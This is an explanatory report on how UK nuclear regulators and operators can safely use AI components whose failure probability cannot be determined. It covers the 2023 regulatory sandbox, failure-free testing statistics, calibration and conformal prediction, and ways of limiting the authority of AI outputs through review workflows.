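# Using AI outputs safely when their uncertainty cannot be determined

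## What it means for an AI component's uncertainty to be undetermined

An AI component is a trained model that does a job inside a larger system, such as marking possible defects in inspection images. Its uncertainty is undetermined when nobody can give a defensible figure or bound for how often it fails in use, or for how wrong a particular output may be. An organisation may still have good reasons to use it, for example because it can process more data than people can, or do a task that would expose them to radiation. The whole system, which includes the component and the equipment, people and procedures around it, must still be safe. Its safety then depends on what the component's outputs are allowed to influence, how people act on them and what happens when they are wrong.

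### The 2023 trial

The need for such arrangements came out of a trial in the UK nuclear industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety and security at nuclear sites, and the Environment Agency ran a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use of a technology before anyone has to make a formal decision about it. UK nuclear regulation mostly sets goals and leaves site operators to demonstrate that they have met them. That is difficult for a new technology with little operating experience, and the regulators ran the trial to find out what a convincing demonstration for AI might contain.

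An expert panel that first met in March 2022 scored candidate AI applications and chose two. One informs the inspection of plant structures, and the other helps to control robotic arms in a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material. Adelard, a safety consultancy within NCC Group, drafted a mock safety case as a basis for discussion. Participants in a "sprint" workshop then picked four difficult topics for each application, which were examined in smaller "deep dive" workshops. The findings came from structured discussion among regulators, operators and specialists, so they are expert judgements, not experimental results. ONR and the Environment Agency published them in November 2023 in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, with a warning that they were not formal regulatory positions.

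The requirement arose from the inspection application. Human inspectors, with help from modelling, detect around 90% of defects in the structures concerned. An AI component could advise them on what to inspect. It could also have a supervisory role, in which inspectors skip any part it classifies as not needing inspection. Existing inspection plans may be more cautious than necessary, so skipping some parts could let inspectors spend their time elsewhere or avoid an unnecessary radiation dose. But in the supervisory role, a wrong output can leave a defect in place with no one looking for it.

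Participants reasoned that an AI output is an interpretation of inputs that are themselves uncertain. Either a noisy sensor reading or a poor interpretation of good data can produce a wrong answer, and someone who sees only the answer cannot easily tell how much each contributed. They concluded that determining the system's precise overall uncertainty would be "difficult or even impossible", and that operators therefore need measures to ensure that people use the outputs appropriately.

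The general findings contain a broader version of this point. It concerns the AI component, uses the phrase "difficult, and potentially impossible", and omits the word "precise", so it allows that even a rough figure may be out of reach. It appears alongside the participants' refusal to put any numerical claim on an AI component. Both versions are hedged, but the requirement does not depend on a proof of impossibility. It applies as soon as an operator wants to use an output and cannot defend a figure for its uncertainty.

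### Failure probability, output error and doubtful evidence

The participants used "uncertainty" to mean several things. Separating them helps, because a good answer about one can leave questions about the others unanswered.

Failure probability is the long-run proportion of uses, under real conditions, in which the component gives a wrong output. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second sandbox, which ONR led in 2025–26 and which included a model that reads radiographs of welds. The model's target was to detect 90% of the defects that call for action, at a 95% confidence level, which is the current industry standard. The 90% is a rate across many defects and the 95% is how strongly a test sample must support that rate, so neither is the chance that a particular weld is sound.

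A failure probability also depends on the mix of inputs, as Adelard stressed in a later study for ONR, NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Suppose a model finds 98% of large defects and 60% of small ones. In a plant where 90% of defects are large, it finds about 94% of all defects. In a plant where half are small, it finds 79%. A figure from one plant would therefore be misleading in the other, even though the model is the same.

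Output error is how far one output lies from the truth. Another project in the second sandbox uses video of falling drops of radioactive sludge to infer how stiff the sludge is, and then advises an operator how far to fill a waste container. The operator needs to know how wrong today's value might be. The project's preliminary target is for the component to characterise at least two out of every three drops correctly. A component that met this target could still be wrong about one drop in every three, and the operator could not tell from the target which drop was wrong or by how much.

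The evidence for either figure may also be unsound. NCC Group gives the medical example of a model meant to find anomalies in radiographs, which could instead learn to recognise the name of the hospital that submitted most of the positive cases. If the test images came from the same hospitals, the model would score well, but its score would be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Another example is the weld model, whose developers train and test it only on images of defects. Such a test can provide evidence about missed defects, but it cannot show how often the model would flag a good weld.

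Most AI components have a test score of some kind, so when their uncertainty is undetermined, it is usually because nobody can justify applying that score to the real conditions of use. More test data from the same source would make the score more precise but would not resolve this doubt.

### "Not yet measured" and "not measurable"

The sludge and weld projects also show two different reasons for lacking an uncertainty figure. The sludge component lacks one temporarily, because its developers have not yet made their data set. They expect to build a test rig, drop materials of known stiffness and compare the component's answers with the true values. They will still have to show that real sludge behaves like the materials on the rig, but they can plan the measurement and have a reason to wait for it.

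As ONR notes, weld manufacturing quality is high and defects are few, so examples for training are scarce. The same scarcity limits testing. If a component detects only 90% of defects, its chance of finding *n* independent defects in a row is 0.9^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 29. A component that finds 29 representative defects without a miss has therefore just met the standard of 90% detection at 95% confidence. Showing 99.9% detection at the same confidence would take 2,995 defects with no misses. Testers would need a comparable number for each type of defect on which they wanted a separate claim, and a manufacturer whose welds are nearly all sound may never produce that many.

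When developers have too few real defects, they can add artificial ones or data from other applications, and ONR advises them to consider early on whether either is appropriate. This enlarges the sample, but the results now include performance on substitutes. Someone must show that this performance carries over to real defects, which is hard to do with so few of them.

Uncertainty can also become undetermined over time. A failure probability that was defensible at commissioning may no longer be defensible a few years later, because cameras and motors age, lighting changes, and an organisation may come to tolerate defects it once rejected, which changes what counts as a correct output. The 2023 participants advised operators who move a model to a new phase of operation to assume its earlier training data is inadequate unless they can demonstrate otherwise.

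If the uncertainty could be measured but hasn't been yet, the operator can use strict arrangements as a stopgap and plan to relax them. If the necessary data cannot exist, the arrangements have to be good enough to keep permanently. A developer may also avoid an affordable test by wrongly claiming that measurement is impossible. Some evidence of performance is always necessary, if only because, as NCC Group points out, a component that is almost never right is unlikely to be worth deploying even when all its failures are tolerable.

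### Safety cases, ALARP and best estimates

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In slides on its history, NCC Group (2026) traces the idea to Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, the North Sea platform where 167 people died in 1988. Offshore operators must now submit a safety case. In the nuclear industry, too, the operator makes the case and the regulator judges it.

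The case has to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this UK test, an operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The sandbox's finding is not itself binding, but it matters in practice because of this duty.

ALARP concerns the risk from the whole system, so it can allow a component whose failure probability nobody can quantify. NCC Group considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, but accepts that using one could be justified if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. This comparison is the weak point of the argument, because an operator needs some idea of how much risk the AI adds, and ONR acknowledges that there is often little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives. The argument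 works best where the component's surroundings limit the harm so firmly that its failure probability hardly matters.

Safety engineers normally handle an uncertain quantity by using either a best estimate or a conservative value. A best estimate is meant to be the most likely value, with no safety margin, while a conservative value deliberately errs on the safe side. If an instrument accurate to within 1 mm measures a pipe wall as 10 mm thick, the best estimate is 10 mm and a conservative value is 9 mm. Engineers can choose 9 mm only because they know the instrument's accuracy.

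This step fails with an AI output. The 2023 participants thought it would be difficult to define and understand how conservative such an output is. A model might overstate the size of defects in one kind of steel, which is the safer error, and understate it in another. A user who saw only the outputs could not tell which was happening. The user also cannot correct the output by applying a margin, because nobody knows how large the margin should be.

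Participants doubted that calling the output a best estimate, with no promised margin, would help the safety case, given how high the uncertainty was. Their doubt seems right, because "best estimate" still implies that the value lies near the truth and is not skewed to one side, which an operator cannot show when the uncertainty is undetermined. Using the label would also carry the problem into later calculations. Probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how often different accidents would occur, takes best-estimate data as its input, and a separate workshop in the trial listed generating such data as a potential use of AI. If the data were skewed by an unknown amount, the accident frequencies calculated from it would be too.

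The participants did think that best-estimate outputs could assist operations. For example, a maintenance team that is going to inspect all twenty valves might use the outputs to decide which to inspect first. A poor ranking would waste some of the team's time, but no safety claim would depend on it.

Plant items of intermediate safety significance are a harder case. For these, the workshop accepted that AI might help to optimise safety margins, provided that users treated the uncertainty conservatively. It is not obvious how to be conservative about an uncertainty of unknown size, but users can leave the output as it is and make the decision based on it more cautious. Where failure would have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advise users to assume that the component has failed, in effect setting its failure probability to 1, and to analyse the system on that basis.

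Little published since removes the need for this approach. ONR reports from its latest research that nobody has yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but that systems combining AI with other technologies could succeed in a wide range of nuclear applications. Adelard did this research and also helped to run the 2023 trial, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. There is some support from elsewhere. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in an international project saw value in AI for real-time monitoring of nuclear operations but found its technical justification an ongoing challenge.

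The designer first checks whether any data could support a bound on the failure probability or on the error of an output. If none could, the designer restricts the component's role so that a wrong output can affect fewer decisions, and chooses a conservative decision rule that keeps harm within a limit even when the output is wrong. Automatic limits then block outputs that nobody should act on, and human reviewers check others against their own evidence. The operator introduces the component in stages, with the strictest controls at the start, and documents the whole arrangement in a safety case. Designers rarely complete these steps in a single pass. For example, they may discover a hazard while writing the safety case and have to restrict the component's role further.

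## Checking whether the uncertainty can be measured or bounded

The most direct way to find a component's failure probability is to run it on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. Even if it makes none, the tester can work out how high the failure probability might still be, because a component that failed often would probably have failed during the test.

### Counting failure-free tests

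Let *p* be the failure probability. The component then passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester chooses a value of *p* to rule out and a confidence level *C*, and runs enough tests that a component as bad as *p* would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

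To claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the tester divides ln 0.05 (−2.9957) by ln 0.999 (−0.0010005). The result, 2,994.2, rounds up to the 2,995 tests mentioned earlier. The 29 weld defects come from the same formula with *p* = 0.1. When *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p* at 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99%, so reducing *p* to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many tests.

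| Failure probability to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Nuclear engineers have run tests on this scale. The Sizewell B power station has a computer-based protection system that shuts the reactor down when sensor readings call for it. Littlewood and Wright (1997) explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that the utility had a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies, and that everyone agreed on how to tell whether the software had responded correctly. The plan was for the system to handle 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies.

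Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original requirement of 1 in 10,000. A review of the wider safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler backup system that did not use software. The regulators accepted the less strict requirement on qualitative evidence, such as the quality of the production process, and the large statistical test was done only after the reactor was licensed.

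Testing cannot verify much stricter requirements. Bishop and colleagues cite a requirement of one failure per billion hours for some flight-critical aircraft systems. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single test unit. Similarly, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note that demonstrating very low accident rates for road vehicles by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

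If developers fix the fault after each failure and the tester repeats the same series of tests, a bad component will eventually pass by luck. Littlewood and Wright therefore proposed a rule that counts the failure against the corrected version. For 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, software that fails on the 1,000th test must pass another 5,635 after it is corrected. If it fails on the first test, it must pass another 6,634.

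Their rule doesn't account for corrections that introduce serious new faults. This is a bigger gap for an AI component, because the usual correction is to retrain it, which can change its answers on inputs it previously got right. After retraining, the tester should discard the earlier successes and start again. The new tests also need fresh cases, since developers may have used the old ones for retraining.

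### The conditions behind the formula

IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, sets conditions for this kind of calculation (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). The test cases must follow the same distribution as the cases met in operation, the tests must be independent of each other, and there must be an adequate way to detect any failure. There must also be more than 100 tests, with no failures.

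A reactor protection system can meet most of these conditions. It resets after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next, and every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so a failure is easy to notice. AI components often do not meet these conditions.

It is easy to overestimate how independent test cases are. If a tester takes 3,000 frames from videos of thirty welds, the component will tend to be right about all the frames of a given weld or wrong about all of them. The sample is then closer to thirty independent tests than to 3,000.

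To notice every failure, the tester needs the true answer to every case. For a weld, this may mean cutting it open. An easier check is to compare the component's answer with an inspector's, but this misses cases where both are wrong. If the check catches only a random half of the failures, 2,995 tests with no apparent failures support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 500, instead of 1 in 1,000.

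The formula also requires the component to stay the same. Some AI components keep learning while in use, and NCC Group considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every change such a component might make to itself is safe. ONR and the Environment Agency also report a recommendation from the 2023 trial that operators lock down AI algorithms and control any modifications. The lock has to cover everything that affects the outputs, including the software that prepares the images, the threshold for reporting a defect and, for a language model, the wording of its instructions.

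### What happens when the inputs change

A failure probability depends on the mix of inputs, as with the large and small defects earlier. Even a small change in the mix can have a large effect if the component does badly on rare inputs. Suppose 99% of a component's inputs are routine, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 1% are rare, with an error rate of 20%. The failure probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299, or about 0.3%. If a new supplier's parts raise the share of rare inputs to 10%, the failure probability becomes 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2.1%, which is about seven times as high.

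An operator who knew both error rates could recalculate the total. Bishop and Povyakalo extend the idea to a system whose error rates are unknown because it has passed every test. They divide the inputs into classes and look for the worst set of error rates still consistent with those test results.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, and the smallest class has only six of them. If real use has the same mix as the tests, the result supports a failure probability of at most about 0.001 at 95% confidence. But if the smallest class makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, the bound is much weaker. A system that failed on 39% of that class would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests, so the overall bound rises to 0.39 × 0.102, or about 0.04, forty times higher.

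Extra tests on the right classes reduce this sensitivity. With 300 more tests on the smallest class, the worst-case bound is about 0.0022. With 300 more on every class, the bound stays at about 0.001 as long as no class's share grows by more than ten percentage points. If the operator knows nothing about the mix of classes, each class needs about 3,000 clean tests.

This method requires a list of the classes that matter. The designers of a reactor protection system have one, because they have already identified the emergencies it must handle. The developers of an image model can list defect types and lighting conditions, but the model may be sensitive to something nobody listed, like the hospital names in the radiographs.

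Outdoor systems have an even longer list of possible surprises. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that a self-driving vehicle works in surroundings that change over time and that nobody can fully specify. They mention manhole covers, which can produce false radar reflections, and lens flare, which can distort a camera image. A developer who has thought of these can test for them, but the bound does not cover classes missing from the list.

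### Allowing for doubt about the claim

An assessor may see no failures in testing and still doubt that the tests represent real use. Being 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly so high that failure is certain. Littlewood and Wright therefore call it dangerously misleading to treat the failure probability as 1 in 1,000.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how much the remaining doubt could matter. They treat confidence as a degree of belief. Suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − *x* that the failure probability is below *y*, and is unwilling to say anything more. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the failure probability is *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

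(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.001, the worst-case figure is 0.01099, or about 1.1%. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so a stronger claim hardly helps. Even 99% confidence in 1 in 100,000 still gives about 1%. To support a worst-case figure of 1 in 1,000, the expert could have 99.95% confidence in 1 in 2,000, but few people could justify that much confidence in anything about an AI component.

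If the assessor is certain that the tests are representative, it is excessive to assume that a component which has just passed thousands of them might fail every time. Suppose the assessor thought every failure probability equally likely before testing. After 4,602 tests without a failure, the chance of failure on the next use would be 1 in 4,604, or about 0.02%, which is fifty times lower than the worst-case figure.

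With an AI component, the assessor is rarely certain that the tests are representative. If an assessor is 95% sure that the test conditions match those in the plant, and does not know how the component would perform if they did not match, no amount of testing can bring the worst-case probability of failure below 5%.

It helps if the assessor can put an upper limit on the failure rate under the wrong conditions. Suppose there is good evidence that the component would fail on at most 20% of uses in those conditions. With 1% doubt that the conditions are right, and a 0.1% failure rate when they are, the overall failure rate is at most 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.3%. Evidence about performance in the wrong conditions can therefore be more useful than another thousand tests in the right ones.

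Evidence from before the tests can also help. Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving vehicles whose design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing begins. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with them.

For example, suppose an engineer is 95% confident before testing that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. This belief alone gives a worst-case figure of about 5%. After 3,000 clean, representative tests, the worst-case figure falls to just over 1 in 10,000, because a component with a much higher failure probability would probably have failed at least one of them. However, this result depends mostly on the engineer's initial belief, which is hard to justify for an AI component. NCC Group notes that AI applications generally lack a specification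 of how they should behave, and that their decision-making is opaque. Engineers therefore have less evidence to support such a belief than they would for conventional software.

Expert judgement is not a reliable substitute for measurement. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts to judge the failure probability of a safety function. Three had serious doubts and gave very high figures. The others were about 90% confident that it was below 0.01, but the average of the values they considered possible was also about 0.01. Such averages are high because a failure probability cannot go below zero but can be far higher than expected. This is another reason to be careful with best estimates, because the most likely value may be 0.003 when the average, which determines how many failures to expect, is 0.01.

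Bloomfield and colleagues report that safety assessors already make a rough correction for this by claiming one level of reliability lower than the evidence suggests. A study group on computers in the UK nuclear industry discussed adding a second principle alongside ALARP that would require operators to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in a claim. Regulators had not adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2011.

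### Confidence scores for individual outputs

A failure probability describes performance over many uses, but an operator often wants to know whether to trust a particular output. Many AI components attach a score to each output, such as "crack, 0.9". The scores are well calibrated if they match the proportion of outputs that are correct. For example, when a well-calibrated component reports 0.9, it is right about 90% of the time.

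To check calibration, a tester groups outputs with similar confidence scores and compares the average score in each group with the proportion of outputs that were correct. If the component gives 1,000 images a score of 0.9 and classifies 800 of them correctly, it is overconfident by ten percentage points in that group. Developers can often correct this by fitting an adjustment to a separate set of labelled data. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This makes the model more or less confident without changing which answer it ranks first.

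A component can be well calibrated and still perform poorly. If 95% of welds are sound, a component that reports "sound, 0.95" for every weld is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding defects.

Calibration also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a component gives a score of 0.9 to 900 clear images, of which it gets 94% right, and to 100 blurred ones, of which it gets 54% right. It gets 900 of the 1,000 images right overall, so its calibration looks perfect. If a dirty lens then blurs half the images and the component still gives each a score of 0.9, its accuracy will fall to 74%, and the operator won't be able to tell from the score.

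In an ensemble, developers train several models on the same task, with different random starting points or different portions of the data, and treat an output as doubtful when the models disagree. If five models each had a 5% failure probability and failed independently, all five would be wrong at once about three times in 10 million. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If none of their training data includes a certain kind of crack, all five may label it a scratch with high confidence. So while disagreement is a good reason to check an output again, agreement is much weaker evidence that the output is correct.

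Developers can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far each new input is from the training data, for instance by comparing the activations they produce in the model. The detector flags any input beyond a chosen distance. Choosing a shorter distance catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more ordinary ones. To estimate how often the detector misses unfamiliar inputs, developers need examples of them, and they can only collect the kinds they have thought of. Even a perfect detector would not give the operator a failure probability, because the model can also give wrong answers to familiar-looking inputs. A monitor can still use the measured distances to decide which outputs to block or redirect.

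Language models raise a further problem, because a user can ask one how sure it is. NCC Group mentions a possible nuclear use in which a model summarises plant data in response to operators' queries. If an operator asks for a percentage, the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its answer. The number might track the model's accuracy, but a tester has to check this by marking a large set of answers and comparing the marks with the stated percentages. The result applies only to similar questions asked in a similar way. Marking is also difficult when a summary contains ten separate statements, since one percentage cannot show which of them is wrong.

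A user can estimate a model's uncertainty without relying on its stated confidence by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. As with an ensemble, agreement does not guarantee that the answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a mathematical guarantee that a score does not. It turns a single output into a range of values, or a set of possible labels, that will contain the truth with a chosen probability.

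Suppose a frozen model estimates the stiffness of sludge, and the developers want ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. They proceed as follows:

1. They collect 99 samples of known stiffness that played no part in training.
2. They run the model on each sample and record the size of its error.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. In general, with *n* samples and a permitted miss rate of α, they take the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
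4. If the 90th error is 4 units, they report each new estimate as a range of plus or minus 4 units.

The guarantee holds because, if the new sample is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked by size. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. This is true however the model works and however good it is, though a poor model produces wide ranges.

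It does assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the samples carries no information, so the new one could just as well have been any of the others. This assumption fails if the sludge changes over time, or if operators use the model only on samples that look odd. The materials on the test rig would also have to be exchangeable with real sludge, which cannot be proved mathematically.

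Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average across samples. If 90% of samples are easy and always fall within their ranges, the other 10% could fall outside theirs every time, and the guarantee would still hold. For a difficult sample, an operator would then see a range labelled 90% that was certain to be wrong. No method can give a useful guarantee for every input without further assumptions, because a particular input will usually have no exact match in the data.

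The average is also taken over possible sets of calibration samples. With only 99 samples, one set might produce ranges that contain the truth 87% of the time and another 93%. Using more samples reduces this variation.

Developers can give the guarantee separately for groups of inputs, such as each type of sludge, by calibrating on each group. Every group needs enough samples, which again makes rare inputs the hardest to cover. A finite range requires at least nine samples per group at 90% and at least 999 at 99.9%. With only 999, the 99.9% range has to be as wide as the largest error among them.

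Conformal prediction is most useful when real cases arrive steadily, someone later learns the true answers, and occasional misses are tolerable. It can then give a defensible bound on output error. For a single critical decision, it gives much less assurance than an operator might infer from the label "90%".

### Can anyone put a number on an AI component?

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission state in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They argue that a system has more internal states as it becomes more complex, so testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They suggest relying on the wider system instead, for example by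 using conventional technology to limit what the AI can output. The document is not formal guidance or a requirement.

When the participants in the 2023 trial refused to make a numerical claim, they noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level (a standard band of reliability) had failed. They also worried that reliability numbers could "drive the wrong behaviours". Their report does not elaborate, but one plausible risk is that a team works to improve the number and stops asking whether it applies.

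Probability is the right way to describe uncertainty about when a program will fail, even if the program always fails on the same inputs, because nobody knows in advance which inputs those are or when they will arrive. Bloomfield and colleagues recall that statisticians gave this argument to software experts who had insisted, some thirty years earlier, that such consistent failures made reliability a meaningless idea for software. The same argument applies to a frozen AI component.

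The failure-free formula also counters part of the regulators' argument about complexity, because it has no term for the number of internal states. A tester can estimate a failure probability from a random sample of real uses without examining the model's internal states, just as a pollster can estimate how a country will vote without understanding how each voter decides. The regulators' case is strong for inputs unlike those in the sample, because complexity does make the model's behavior on them harder to predict.

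Statisticians do not claim that testing can support every number an operator might want. Strigini (2025) observes that writing out a probabilistic argument formally can show that a claim is outlandish, while a similar but more modest claim might be provable. Proving the modest claim usually also takes evidence that the formal argument shows to be missing. His example is the statistician Bev Littlewood, who in the 1980s began to ask how Airbus could support a figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights for its computerised flight controls.

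The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a component is frozen and does a narrow task, and testers can sample its real inputs and check the answers, they can bound its failure probability, so it is too strong to say that no method exists for such a component. ONR's second sandbox included a weld model with a numerical target for detection, although setting a target is different from accepting a claim that the model meets it. But many proposed nuclear uses involve rare defects, changing conditions or answers that nobody can easily check. For these, the regulators are right that a number from a test would not be a reliable basis for safety.

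*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still describes gaps in assurance between autonomous AI systems and conventional safety-critical ones. It proposes extensions to existing methods that may partly reduce those gaps.

### Sorting a component

A designer can decide what to claim about a component by checking four things in order. The answers may differ for each kind of error, so the designer should do the checks separately for missed defects, false alarms and the size of errors.

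1. Can someone define a wrong output and reliably recognise one? If not, the uncertainty is undetermined, because there is nothing to count.
2. Is the component frozen, and are there enough independent test cases from its real conditions of use that played no part in its development? If so, the uncertainty is measured, and the designer can state the result with its confidence level.
3. If the test cases differ from real use, can the designer state the differences as specific assumptions and defend each one? Examples are a limit on how common a class of input will become, or evidence that artificial defects are as hard to find as real ones. If so, the uncertainty is bounded under assumptions. The designer should calculate the bound for the worst case that the assumptions allow and add the remaining doubt about the assumptions themselves.
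4. Is the resulting figure low enough to support the decision? A bound of 4% is no help if the safety case needs 0.1%. For that use, the designer should treat the component as if its uncertainty were undetermined.

The uncertainty of a component that reads serial numbers from waste drums would count as measured if staff had checked a year of its readings at the same site against the drums. The weld model's rate of missed defects could be bounded under assumptions if its developers can show that their artificial defects resemble real ones. Its false alarm rate is undetermined as long as they test it only on images of defects. The sludge component's uncertainty is undetermined now but could become bounded once the rig has produced data. The uncertainty of the AI that would tell inspectors which structures to skip is undetermined, because nobody would check the skipped structures and find its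 mistakes.

The result applies only to one version of the component in one use, so the operator has to repeat the checks after retraining the component, moving it to another plant or finding that an assumption no longer holds. Evidence gathered in service may make it possible to bound the uncertainty when it could not be bounded before.

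## Deciding what the AI output may influence

An operator who cannot tell how often an AI component is wrong can still control what its errors lead to. The operator should therefore first decide which decisions the component's output feeds into and who else has to agree before anything changes. The same unknown error rate that might waste an engineer's afternoon when the component sorts old reports could leave a crack growing in a pipe when it cancels inspections.

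An AI output's role depends largely on how much authority it has. Participants in the 2023 trial distinguished between outputs that are one input to a decision, outputs that are decisions for a person to check, and outputs that take effect without a check.

### Four ways to arrange an inspection

ONR and the Environment Agency show how these differences would work in practice with four possible workflows for inspecting plant structures.

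In the usual workflow, which doesn't use AI, inspectors examine the structure and write a report, automatic equipment supplies further results, and an expert panel considers both before deciding. If an inspector misreads an image, the equipment's results may differ from the report, so the panel may notice the error before it decides. If the inspector and the equipment both miss a defect, it stays hidden until a later inspection finds it or the part fails.

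In the second workflow, an AI component interprets the inspection report and passes its conclusions to the panel. The panel still has the original results, so members who read them can notice a wrong output before acting on it. However, a mistake in the inspectors' report can affect both the component's output and the panel's judgment. Participants suggested that one panel member could represent the AI system in discussions and explain, for example, that the component was trained on few images of the steel being inspected.

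The third workflow removes the panel. The component makes separate decisions using the results of automatic inspection, and people can review those decisions. An unnecessary inspection soon becomes obvious because the inspectors find nothing, but a mistaken decision to skip an inspection goes unnoticed unless someone reopens the case. With monthly reviews, a wrong decision can stand for a month, or much longer if nobody picks it for review.

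The weld project in ONR's second sandbox resembles this workflow. One AI component would clear radiographs or mark them as showing defects, and another would sort the defects into acceptable and actionable ones. A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared films. If the sample were a random one in twenty, each missed defect would have a 5% chance of being in it. Even if ten films each had a missed defect, the chance that the sample included any of them would be only 40%. The AI's reports of actionable defects would therefore serve as advice to the radiographer, but most of its clearances would in effect be final decisions. Designers should set the permitted role separately for each kind of output.

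In the fourth workflow, sensors monitor the structure continuously and the component makes decisions that nobody reviews. With no report or panel, people would learn of an error only from its effects, such as a leak, or from a separate inspection. Participants expected AI to stay offline for now, meaning its output cannot affect the plant unless a person acts. They thought AI might start making decisions directly in applications with no safety, security or environmental significance.

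ONR and the Environment Agency recommend considering a separate hazard analysis for each way of deploying the system, because errors come to light differently in each. An analysis that relies on the panel to catch mistakes is not valid for a deployment without the panel.

### Whether anyone can check the output in time

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort uses of AI on a grid by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the AI has. They distinguish autonomy, the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed the system for, from automation, in which a system follows rules set in advance. For example, a conventional protection system that shuts down a reactor at a fixed temperature is automated.

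| | AI informs or assists people | AI decides, with people supervising or absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | People can verify the output before acting on it. Example: help with designing or maintaining safety systems | People may be unable to verify the output in time. Example: AI-optimised control and protection |
| **Failure has little or no direct effect on safety or security** | Operators may have the most freedom in how they deploy the AI | People may have less time to respond to faults, and the AI needs more upkeep |

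The two columns in the top row differ in whether people can verify an output before it takes effect. If an AI component proposes a change to the design of a safety system, engineers can spend weeks checking it before anyone builds it. If a component adjusts a control system every second, a person might be able to check each adjustment in principle, but the state of the plant would have changed by the time they finished. The regulators conclude that either the AI must work properly or more robust systems must limit the effects of its failure. When the component's uncertainty is undetermined, the operator cannot rely on the AI working properly, so other systems have to provide the protection.

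An output belongs in the right-hand column if the person approving it does not have time to check it and then act. Suppose an operator has 15 minutes to respond to a recommendation before the plant reaches a limit. An independent measurement takes 10 minutes, the decision takes 3 and closing a valve takes 4. That adds up to 17 minutes, so the output belongs in the right-hand column even though a person formally approves it.

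Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. NCC Group gives the example of an AI component that proposes designs, which conventional software then evaluates. Most proposals could be bad without causing harm, as long as the evaluation reliably rejects the bad ones. The checks have to be thorough, because an error that gets through could remain unnoticed in a safety system. If several reactors used the same tool, they could all have the same fault.

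The regulators present the grid as one way to think about risk and do not use it to quantify risk. The aim of the second sandbox was to move gradually from uses in the bottom left of the grid towards the centre, which is still well short of unsupervised control of safety systems.

### Grading by the significance of the plant part

At the trial's workshop on plant data, the suggested uses of AI also depended on how significant the part was for safety. For parts of low significance, participants thought AI could inform automated processes and let operators test ideas safely. For the intermediate parts discussed earlier, it could help optimise safety margins if users treated its uncertainty conservatively. For the most significant parts, ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in a safety case, though it might offer insights from component data and help engineers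 understand how cautious their existing margins are.

An operator could therefore give the same component different roles at one site. The component might choose inspection points automatically for a drain whose failure would be harmless, but only provide extra information to the panel that makes decisions about a reactor vessel.

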